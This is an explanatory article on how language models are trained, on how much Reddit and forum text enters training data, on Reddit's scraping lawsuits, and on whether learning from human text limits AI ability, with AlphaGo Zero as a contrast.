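# Does training on web and social-media text limit AI to human-like reasoning, and what does data curation change?

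## How a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The program's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a training algorithm runs the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Later stages of training turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

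The public web includes textbooks and court rulings, but also spam, forum quarrels and comment threads on sites such as Reddit. People disagree about whether and how this mixture matters. Much of the disagreement depends on which text is used at which stage of training, how much of it there is, and who or what wrote it.

Companies that sell the strongest models publish few details of how they train them. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly all of them. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. Olmo 3 is a good guide to the order of the training stages, but because it is well behind the best models of 2026, it is a weaker guide to what OpenAI or Google puts into each stage.

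### Collecting and filtering the text

The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 releases of it, running to the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text, then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short and very long documents, and anything that a language detector did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Most were copies, because the archive visits the same sites repeatedly, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. They then used a quality filter, a small trained classifier that scores each page, to help decide which pages went into training and how often.

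The finished mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. A token, the unit that the model predicts, is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Most of the rest is web pages about mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together account for 0.04%. People wrote nearly all of this text for other people, although earlier language models presumably generated some of the pages from 2023 and 2024.

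### Pretraining and the next-token loss

Pretraining is next-token prediction on that mix. The model receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

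$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given everything before it".

Suppose a page reads "She drank her tea with milk", and the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.25, "with" 0.125 and "milk" 0.5, treating each of these words as one token. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three penalties are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 1.39, the same as for a model that gave the correct word a probability of 0.25 every time. The penalty is large when the model gives the correct word a very low probability. If it had given "milk" only 0.01, the penalty for that word would have been 4.61.

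After each batch of text, the algorithm computes the small change to each weight that would lower the loss, then makes those changes. The larger Olmo model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, so the algorithm adjusted its weights well over half a million times.

The training formula has no term for truth, spelling or good sense. If a page contains a mistake, the prediction that scores best on that page repeats the mistake. But the probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the best continuation of a chemistry textbook differs from that of a joke thread about chemistry.

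The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

To write anything, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, reshapes the probabilities before each pick. The new probability of a token is proportional to the old one raised to the power $1/T$:

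$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate tokens and only makes the results add up to 1. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T=1$ these stay the same. At $T=0.5$ the formula squares each and rescales, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T=2$ it takes square roots and rescales, which brings them closer together, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, and whoever runs the model can choose a different temperature for each use. Ettinger and colleagues sampled at 1.0 during reinforcement learning and at 0.6 when they tested the finished models.

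### Midtraining

Towards the end of base-model training, developers switch to a smaller, more selective body of text. This phase is usually called midtraining, a term that, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen skills, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, without losing general competence.

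Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the size of the pretraining mix, and its authorship is very different. Ettinger and colleagues label about 57% of it synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote the text. For one part, they generated 100 similar new problems from each of the 7,500 problems in a standard mathematics training set. For another, Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote web pages about mathematics. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, also turned posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the mix. Olmo 3 may therefore learn a fact from a Reddit comment through a question that GPT-4o mini wrote.

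The change in training data had a large effect for its size. The 32-billion-weight model's average on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7 after midtraining. A further stage of training on long documents, which lets the model handle longer inputs, lowered the average to 61.4.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Everything after the base model is post-training. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three steps.

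Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on about 2.3 million examples of requests followed by good answers. Some of the requests come from people's conversations with chatbots. Most of the answers come from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, shifting probability towards the better answer in each pair. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs without asking anyone to judge the answers. They took the preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model would usually do better. They used this method because training their model to imitate more of the larger model's answers made it worse, while training it on the contrast between strong and weak answers still improved it.

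In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it writes itself instead of imitating supplied answers. It writes several attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the tokens of the above-average attempts more probable. The developers assembled about 105,000 prompts for this step. In mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference answer, and in coding, it runs the model's code against tests. Training on answers that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scores each reply between 0 and 1.

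Most of the computing still goes into the base model. About 47 of the roughly 56 days it took to train the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think went to pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage.

Researchers can train models in the same order on a smaller budget and with fewer stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, then on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. They left out reinforcement learning.

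For commercial models the ingredients are public and the quantities are not. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources on its list include:

- Common Crawl and pages from OpenAI's own crawler
- data from third parties
- user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, where settings and policies allow it
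- synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised models
- examples of office work that experienced professionals helped to create.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical texts the company acquired and preference data for reinforcement learning. Neither document gives each source's share of the data or the training stage at which it is used. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says in two sentences that its newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets, then underwent substantial post-training towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions how much of the models' training data humans produced.

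### Training on a text, looking it up, and rating an answer

The text a model trains on, the text it looks up while answering, and the ratings people give its answers have different effects, and changing one does not necessarily change the others. Arguments about Reddit and AI often fail to distinguish them.

Training on a page slightly changes the model's weights. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, a commentary on a personal website, points out that the model does not keep a searchable copy of the page. A model can still recite some passages, especially ones that appeared many times in its training data. Looking up a page does not change the weights. The chatbot sends a query to a search system, the text of the results is added to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model writes an answer that may cite them. That text is absent from a new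 conversation unless another search retrieves it.

Many of the press figures on Reddit's importance to AI count citations, so they measure what AI systems look up when answering. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites an analysis by the marketing platform Profound, which put Reddit at 6.3% of citations in the search assistant Perplexity, 2.3% in Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% in ChatGPT. These shares can change very quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that another tracking firm, Promptwatch, found Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT Search citations from mid-July to 7 August 2026, and 0.52% from 14 August. Promptwatch thinks ChatGPT changed how it selects sources, though it has not fully ruled out a fault in its own data collection. Either way, whatever the model had learned from Reddit in training stayed in its weights.

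The confusion also affects how people explain errors. Google's AI Overviews notoriously produced a pizza recipe with glue in it, which Columbia Journalism Review attributes to Reddit's prominence in AI training data. But AI Overviews draws on pages that Google's search has just found, so a joke on Reddit could have reached the answer without being in the training data.

Developers use human ratings in post-training. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, outline the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators or users say which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators judge answers but need not write any. Some methods replace their judgements with written rules. In Anthropic's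 Constitutional AI, a set of principles guides the critique and revision of answers, and this process produces the preferences for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment teaches a model to reason over a set of policies before it answers. A habit learned from raters or rules could persist even if developers replaced all the Reddit threads in the pretraining data with textbooks.

Developers treat the choice of pretraining text as one of several ways to shape a model's behaviour. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that improvements in the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend) range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch so they could vary what the text said about AI systems and see whether the models' behaviour changed.

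The dispute over web text is mainly about three questions. Does low-quality text still make a model worse after filters have removed much of it and the model has gone through later training stages? Does learning to predict what people wrote limit a model to what people can do? And does the choice of text affect how a model behaves, as well as what it knows?

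## How much Reddit and comment text goes into training

"Trained on Reddit" can mean that Reddit users wrote the training text or only that they helped choose it. The second meaning applies to the best-documented early case.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The researchers wanted text on as many subjects and in as many styles as possible, because they suspected that a large enough model would learn tasks such as translation from examples that occur naturally in writing. For example, a news story might quote a politician in French and then give the English. Common Crawl had plenty of text, but an earlier team had found many of its documents mostly unintelligible, and Radford and colleagues ran into similar problems.

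OpenAI used Reddit's voting system to choose web pages for GPT-2's training data because checking pages by hand would have been too expensive. Reddit users post links to other sites and vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. OpenAI collected the pages behind all 45 million outbound links with at least 3 karma. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the text, it had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, for GPT-2, with no links from after December 2017. It also removed Wikipedia pages, because other datasets often use them and their text could have overlapped with the tests for the model.

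The dataset, called WebText, therefore consists of pages that Reddit users recommended and excludes the comments on those links. Three karma is a low threshold, and Radford and colleagues treat it as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, educational or funny. WebText is also tiny by current standards, with less than a thousandth as many documents as the 9.7 billion that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates.

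### Comment sections as a share of web text

Developers built some early open datasets, such as the Pile and RedPajama, from separately named sources, so anyone could see how much text came from each. Newer datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM draw entirely on Common Crawl and include no summary of their contents. Threads and comment sections are mixed in with other text, so finding out how common they are requires classifying the pages.

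Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a sample of Common Crawl by format. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens and kept 200 billion after removing junk and duplicates. They then defined 24 formats, from academic writing to spam. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, labelled 80,000 pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels classified the whole sample.

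The "comment section" category covers any page with multiple posts or comments, including Reddit threads, other discussion forums and comments under news articles and blogs. It combines forums with comment sections because the labelling models often could not clearly distinguish the two. Sites with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Quora and Stack Exchange, have their own category.

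The table gives the percentage of text in some of these formats, first in the cleaned sample and then in what two widely used quality filters would select from it.

| Format | Cleaned web text | Selected by FineWeb-Edu | Selected by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
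| Encyclopaedic and similar articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Comment sections and forums make up about 8.3% of the cleaned text. Reddit is only one of the sites in that category, so its share is presumably well below that, unless the classifier put many Reddit pages in other categories. The figures are approximate, since on pages whose format the large model classified with high confidence, the small model gave the same label 91.8% of the time overall and only 80.5% in its worst category.

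Personal blogs contain nearly three times as much text as comment sections and forums, so they are probably the bigger concern for anyone worried about models learning from amateurs. Blogs, comment sections, forums, question-and-answer sites and user reviews together make up about a third of the cleaned web. Much of this text is presumably harmless or useful, such as a careful blog post about repairing a boiler, but nobody edited most of it the way a newspaper or journal edits its articles.

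Filtering can reduce or increase the share of comment text. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, roughly halves the share of comment sections. The DCLM filter increases it by about half. This filter selects text that resembles a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4 but also includes explanations from a Reddit forum. Two developers who applied these filters to the same crawl could end up with shares of comment text that differ almost threefold.

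If comment sections made up the same share of the Common Crawl pages in Olmo 3's pretraining mix as they do of unfiltered Common Crawl, they would account for about 6% of the whole mix. That is roughly 370 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply. The actual figure could be higher or lower because Olmo 3's developers filtered and reweighted the web pages.

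A source's share of training tokens is also an imperfect measure of its influence. Repetitive text could add little even in large amounts, and a small amount of text could matter a lot if it contained something the rest of the web lacked, such as people explaining which of two repairs had worked.

### Reddit's claim about its own importance

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, describes a much greater dependence. At a Fast Company event on 19 May 2026, he said that language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*. He called the site one of the largest single sources of training data and said that the models regurgitate what they have consumed, a large part of which is human conversation on Reddit.

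Huffman's company sells this data. Reddit began charging for commercial access to its data interface in 2023 and announced licences with Google and OpenAI in 2024. At the same event, Huffman said the company was "open for business", although he announced no third deal. His remarks are partly a sales pitch. They may still be true, but they need support from someone with less at stake.

The claim about the largest single sources is plausible but weaker than it sounds. The sample that Wettig and colleagues classified contains text from about 14.7 million web domains, so a site could rank near the top with one or two per cent of the total. Huffman's picture of models made largely from Reddit conversation is harder to reconcile with the sample, in which all comment sections and forums together have a natural share of 8.3%.

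A licensed developer could use far more than that. It can get text directly from Reddit, within the terms of its contract, and give it as much weight in training as it likes. Reddit's share of Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to how much Reddit text Google or OpenAI uses. Reddit has also restricted many search engines' crawlers, but not Google's. If it also restricted Common Crawl's crawler, newer releases of the archive will contain less Reddit text than older ones.

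The licensing terms that Reddit has described are more about control and cooperation than the amount of data. According to Observer, Huffman said that the deals typically limit how the other company can use and access the data, and include joint work on AI products. He also said that Reddit wants to stop companies from using its data to identify people, target them with advertising or replace the site. A company could use licensed data in a search product or to train a model, so a deal does not show how many Reddit tokens went into any particular model.

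The public summaries of training data from OpenAI and Anthropic do not give any source's share. Even an exact figure would not settle the stronger part of Huffman's claim, that models would be different without Reddit. To test that, a developer would have to train one model with Reddit text and another on otherwise identical data with comparable text in its place, then compare the results.

GPT-2 gives Huffman's argument some support. Reddit users helped select the training data for this early OpenAI model, and without them OpenAI would have needed another way to find readable pages. But they contributed by voting on links, while Huffman's argument is about the value of their conversations.

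### What citation counts measure

Huffman also said that Reddit is the most cited platform across all models, crediting Profound, the marketing firm whose 2025 figures Axios reported. That claim is about what chatbots look up. Semafor's *Chatbots are learning from Reddit and LinkedIn* (2026) is based on a study by Semrush, another marketing company, which found that leading AI models mostly cite those two sites. Although the headline refers to learning, the study counted citations, not training data.

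Chatbots can frequently cite a source that makes up a tiny share of their training text. Suppose a Reddit thread of 2,000 tokens contains a good answer to a common question about mattresses. A chatbot with a search tool might retrieve and cite the thread 50,000 times in a month. In a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, the thread would supply 2,000 of 5.9 trillion tokens, however often chatbots cite it. Conversely, a model trained on millions of Reddit comments would cite none of them when it answered without searching.

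The most cited site can also account for only a small share of citations, as Profound's 2025 figures showed. The gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT in those figures presumably comes from how each product searches for and selects its sources, and it does not show which company used more Reddit text in training.

Errors in search-based answers, such as the pizza recipe with glue, are equally poor evidence about training. To prevent a repeat, a developer would first look at how the system selects and reads sources. Even if Reddit were removed from the pretraining data, a search could still retrieve its jokes from the web.

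### The lawsuits over scraping

Reddit has sued two AI companies that it says took its content without permission. The case against Anthropic is directly about training. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Reddit filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic scraped Reddit's content to train Claude. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Reddit alleges more than 100,000 attempts to access its data since July 2024. Anthropic said at the time that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself vigorously.

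The number of attempts is a poor guide to how much Reddit text Claude's training data contains. If each attempt had fetched one page, the total would be about 0.001% of the number of documents Olmo 3's developers had after removing duplicates. But an attempt might fail, or fetch much more than one page. The count also leaves out anything Anthropic collected before July 2024 or obtained through an archive such as Common Crawl.

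Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that fair use, which had helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not against a claim for breach of contract. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were in substance about copying and that federal copyright law therefore overrode them. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

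At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. He also said Reddit had alleged the contract but not yet proved it. Thompson's order states that the agreement binds both companies, but as Rijo points out, such an order decides only which court hears a case, and its statements rest on the allegations in Reddit's complaint.

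Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the case. Berg (2026) reports in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit* that a San Francisco judge largely refused in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), the claims of breach of contract, interference and unfair competition survived, and Reddit was allowed to amend its claims of unjust enrichment and trespass. The judge has not decided whether Anthropic is liable.

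Reddit based its interference claim partly on Claude output stating that it did not know whether Reddit user data scraped for its training had been deleted. That may be enough while the judge is deciding only whether Reddit has alleged a proper claim. But it is very weak evidence of what Anthropic did with the data, because a model's weights contain no inventory of its training documents and no record of later deletions.

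The case against Perplexity is harder to classify. Reddit sued the company and three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a New York federal court in 2025. Google may show Reddit's posts in its search results under an agreement between the two companies. According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, Reddit alleges that the scrapers got around Google's technical protections, collected the posts from those results, and so gave Perplexity access to text that Reddit had tried to block.

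Weld (2026), in *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, describes the purpose of the scraping as training Perplexity's models. But Perplexity's main product is a search assistant, and copied search results are at least as useful for answering current questions as for training a model. A ruling for Reddit could therefore restrict what chatbots can look up without changing what any model trains on.

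On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's central claim proceed, finding that Reddit had adequately alleged that Perplexity and SerpApi evaded technical measures protecting the content (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). He dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because federal copyright law overrides them. Anthropic had made the same argument in California, where it mostly failed.

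Critics doubt that Reddit should be able to bring such a case. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. He also reports that another judge had just dismissed a similar lawsuit by Google against SerpApi, while leaving Google free to file it again. Engelmayer distinguished the two cases because Google had said only in general terms that it held licences to show copyrighted material, whereas Reddit pointed to a licence with Google that expressly forbids certain uses of Reddit's data.

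The dispute over who owns the posts has continued. *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in October one scraping company defended its antitrust counterclaims, arguing that Reddit's users own the content and that Reddit restricts access to it anticompetitively. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in December a judge largely refused to release Oxylabs from the case, although the company had argued that it also offers its services for legitimate purposes and that it is based in Lithuania.

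## The case that human text limits models to human ability

The best argument that human text limits a model does not depend on the text being bad. It would apply just as well to a model trained only on textbooks and peer-reviewed papers, because it rests on the aim of next-token prediction:

1. Pretraining changes the weights so that the model's predictions match its training text more closely.
2. The best possible match is a model whose probabilities equal the frequencies with which people continue each text.
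3. People wrote the text, so none of it is better than the best human work.
4. A model trained only in this way therefore does not exceed people.

Premise 2 follows from the formula for the loss. Let $p(x)$ be the share of writers who would continue a given text with token $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss at that point in the text is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

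The first term on the right, the entropy, measures how unpredictable people are at that point and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human frequencies. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so any departure from the human frequencies raises the loss, even if it brings the model closer to the truth.

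Suppose 70% of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A more accurate model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, so training would push it towards the common mistake.

Under this argument, a model can still write like an expert when the preceding text suggests that an expert is writing, but it can't produce a continuation better than anyone would have written.

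Critics dispute how the first three premises apply to real models, partly because predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it. The word "only" in the conclusion also means that it does not cover assistants, which go through post-training with other aims. Showing that assistants are limited too would take a further argument.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human ratings also limit models. In their view, a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the model learns to write recipes that look good to experts. A strange recipe that would taste better gets a low score, but it can score higher if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted.

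### Whose ability is the limit?

"Human ability" is ambiguous, and the size of the supposed limit depends on what it means. Imagine a web written by ten people: a doctor, a chemist and eight others who know little about either subject. A model trained on their writing might be limited to:

- the average writer, in which case it answers most medical questions badly
- the best writer on each question, in which case it matches the doctor on medicine and the chemist on chemistry, and is already a better all-rounder than any of the ten
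- the pooled knowledge of all the writers, in which case it can also combine something the doctor wrote with something the chemist wrote and reach a conclusion that neither had reached
- nothing in particular, in which case it might discover things that do not follow from anything the ten people know.

Combining existing knowledge can produce new ideas. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described effects of fish oil on the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two sets of papers barely cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment, without doing an experiment. A model that could do this across all published science would be very useful, but it would still be working within the pooled knowledge of the people who wrote its training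 text.

The premises support the claim that, on any single passage, a model can do no better than the best writer in its training data. They don't support the popular claim that a model trained on Reddit will reason like an average Reddit user, because the best prediction depends on the preceding text.

Silver and Sutton defend something closer to the pooled-knowledge limit, writing that agents trained by today's human-centred methods "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a similar view from Sutton, that language models lack the human ability to generate new knowledge through experience. But the limit varies within Silver and Sutton's essay. They also say that imitation reproduces many human capabilities "to a competent level", which is a much lower standard. They end by predicting capabilities beyond those of any human, which a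 model could reach in some fields just by pooling what different people know.

Some critics of the argument's premises hold the opposite view, that predicting human text imposes no fixed limit. Many researchers hold a weaker version. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to improve substantially.

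It is hard to test whether models are limited to pooled human knowledge, because almost any new idea has old parts. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an early study in which 936 AI agents chose and ran their own research projects on broad themes set by humans. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 89% of the human papers in the comparison. Silver and Sutton would expect this gap. But 20% is well above zero, and the figure does not show how many of those ideas combined existing ones.

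### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton say that the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. They give two reasons. The first is that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the high-quality sources that can improve a strong model. The second is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are beyond what people currently understand, so no existing text contains them.

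The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, first released in 2022 and revised in 2024. They put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and the possibility of training on the same text several times. They expected language models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had been.

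Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, is about 2% of the central estimate. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, more than 10 trillion, is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show how close the largest developers are to that estimate. The estimate covers text of every kind, but Silver and Sutton are concerned with text that can improve an already strong model, which is presumably far scarcer. For example, another million web pages explaining how to solve quadratic equations would count toward the estimate but would hardly improve such a model.

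They also say that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. OpenAI has since published how the perplexity of its pretraining (another form of the loss, so lower is better) improved over time, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. But perplexity can keep improving while progress slows, and the improvement can come from larger models or better methods as well as from more text.

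A shortage of human text is a reason to expect slower or more expensive progress, but neither a shortage nor a slowdown would establish a limit on ability. By the argument from the loss, a model trained only to predict human writing would get no better than the people who wrote it, even with an endless supply of new text and however long training went on. A system that has run out of human examples, or never had any, can still exceed people if it has something else to learn from. The claim about a human limit therefore depends on the argument about imitation and on evidence from systems that learned in other ways.

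### What learning from experience would involve

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn mostly from data the systems generate by acting in the world. They think a model will outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data, while an agent's experience becomes more advanced as the agent improves. For example, a better mathematician attempts harder problems and learns from the results.

The proposal continues an argument Sutton made in a 2019 essay. According to The Decoder, he argued that the biggest advances in AI had come from systems that learn with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge, and that these systems eventually outperform those built around researchers' own intuitions.

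The proposed agents would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh in each conversation, as today's chatbots do. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adjust its advice to long-term trends. Besides exchanging text with a user, the agents would run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The agents' rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards and give examples such as exam results for a teaching assistant, the measured strength of a new material, and carbon dioxide levels for an agent that works on climate change. A user would still set the goal. If someone asked to get fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward that combined heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination if the user was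 unhappy with the results.

Finally, the agents would develop their own ways of reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they want agents to build models of the world that predict the results of their actions.

Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment to illustrate the danger of imitating human reasoning. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each stage by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that even a very sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" without testing its ideas against the real world in this way.

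I think this thought experiment proves less than intended, because human text also contains records of experiments and observations. Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits largely from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. Human text might therefore support many discoveries that its writers missed, and the thought experiment applies best to questions that existing observations can't settle.

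### Go with and without human games

The most important evidence that AI can learn without human examples comes from board games. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) reports that AlphaGo learned Go by studying games between humans, while its successor AlphaZero taught itself.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes how Silver, Huang and colleagues built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. This stage closely resembles language-model pretraining, except that the network predicts moves instead of tokens. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol,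 one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished professional commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated human players would almost never have chosen it, and training on more human games would have kept the move's probability low.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used no human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and learned by self-play:

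1. The network looks at a position. It outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate, $v$, of who will win.
2. A search program uses those outputs to explore about 1,600 possible continuations. It spends more of them on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far in the search.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
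4. The rules determine the winner, which gives a result, $z$, of $+1$ or $-1$.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
6. The improved network plays the next games.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the training loss for each position is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

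where $p(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search's attempts that began with that move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search tries them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The new targets are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so the network learns to prefer the second move. In later games the search starts from that better guess and can look further ahead.

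The second part of this formula has the same form as the next-token prediction loss, which trains a language model in pretraining to match what people wrote. AlphaGo Zero instead learned to match a player slightly better than itself, its own network aided by search, and the results of finished games provided a check on this process. As the network improved, the player it imitated also improved.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, among other changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. In a fairer test in the same paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting the moves of human professionals, but AlphaGo Zero was the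 stronger player within 24 hours of training. This is direct evidence that matching human play is a different goal from playing well.

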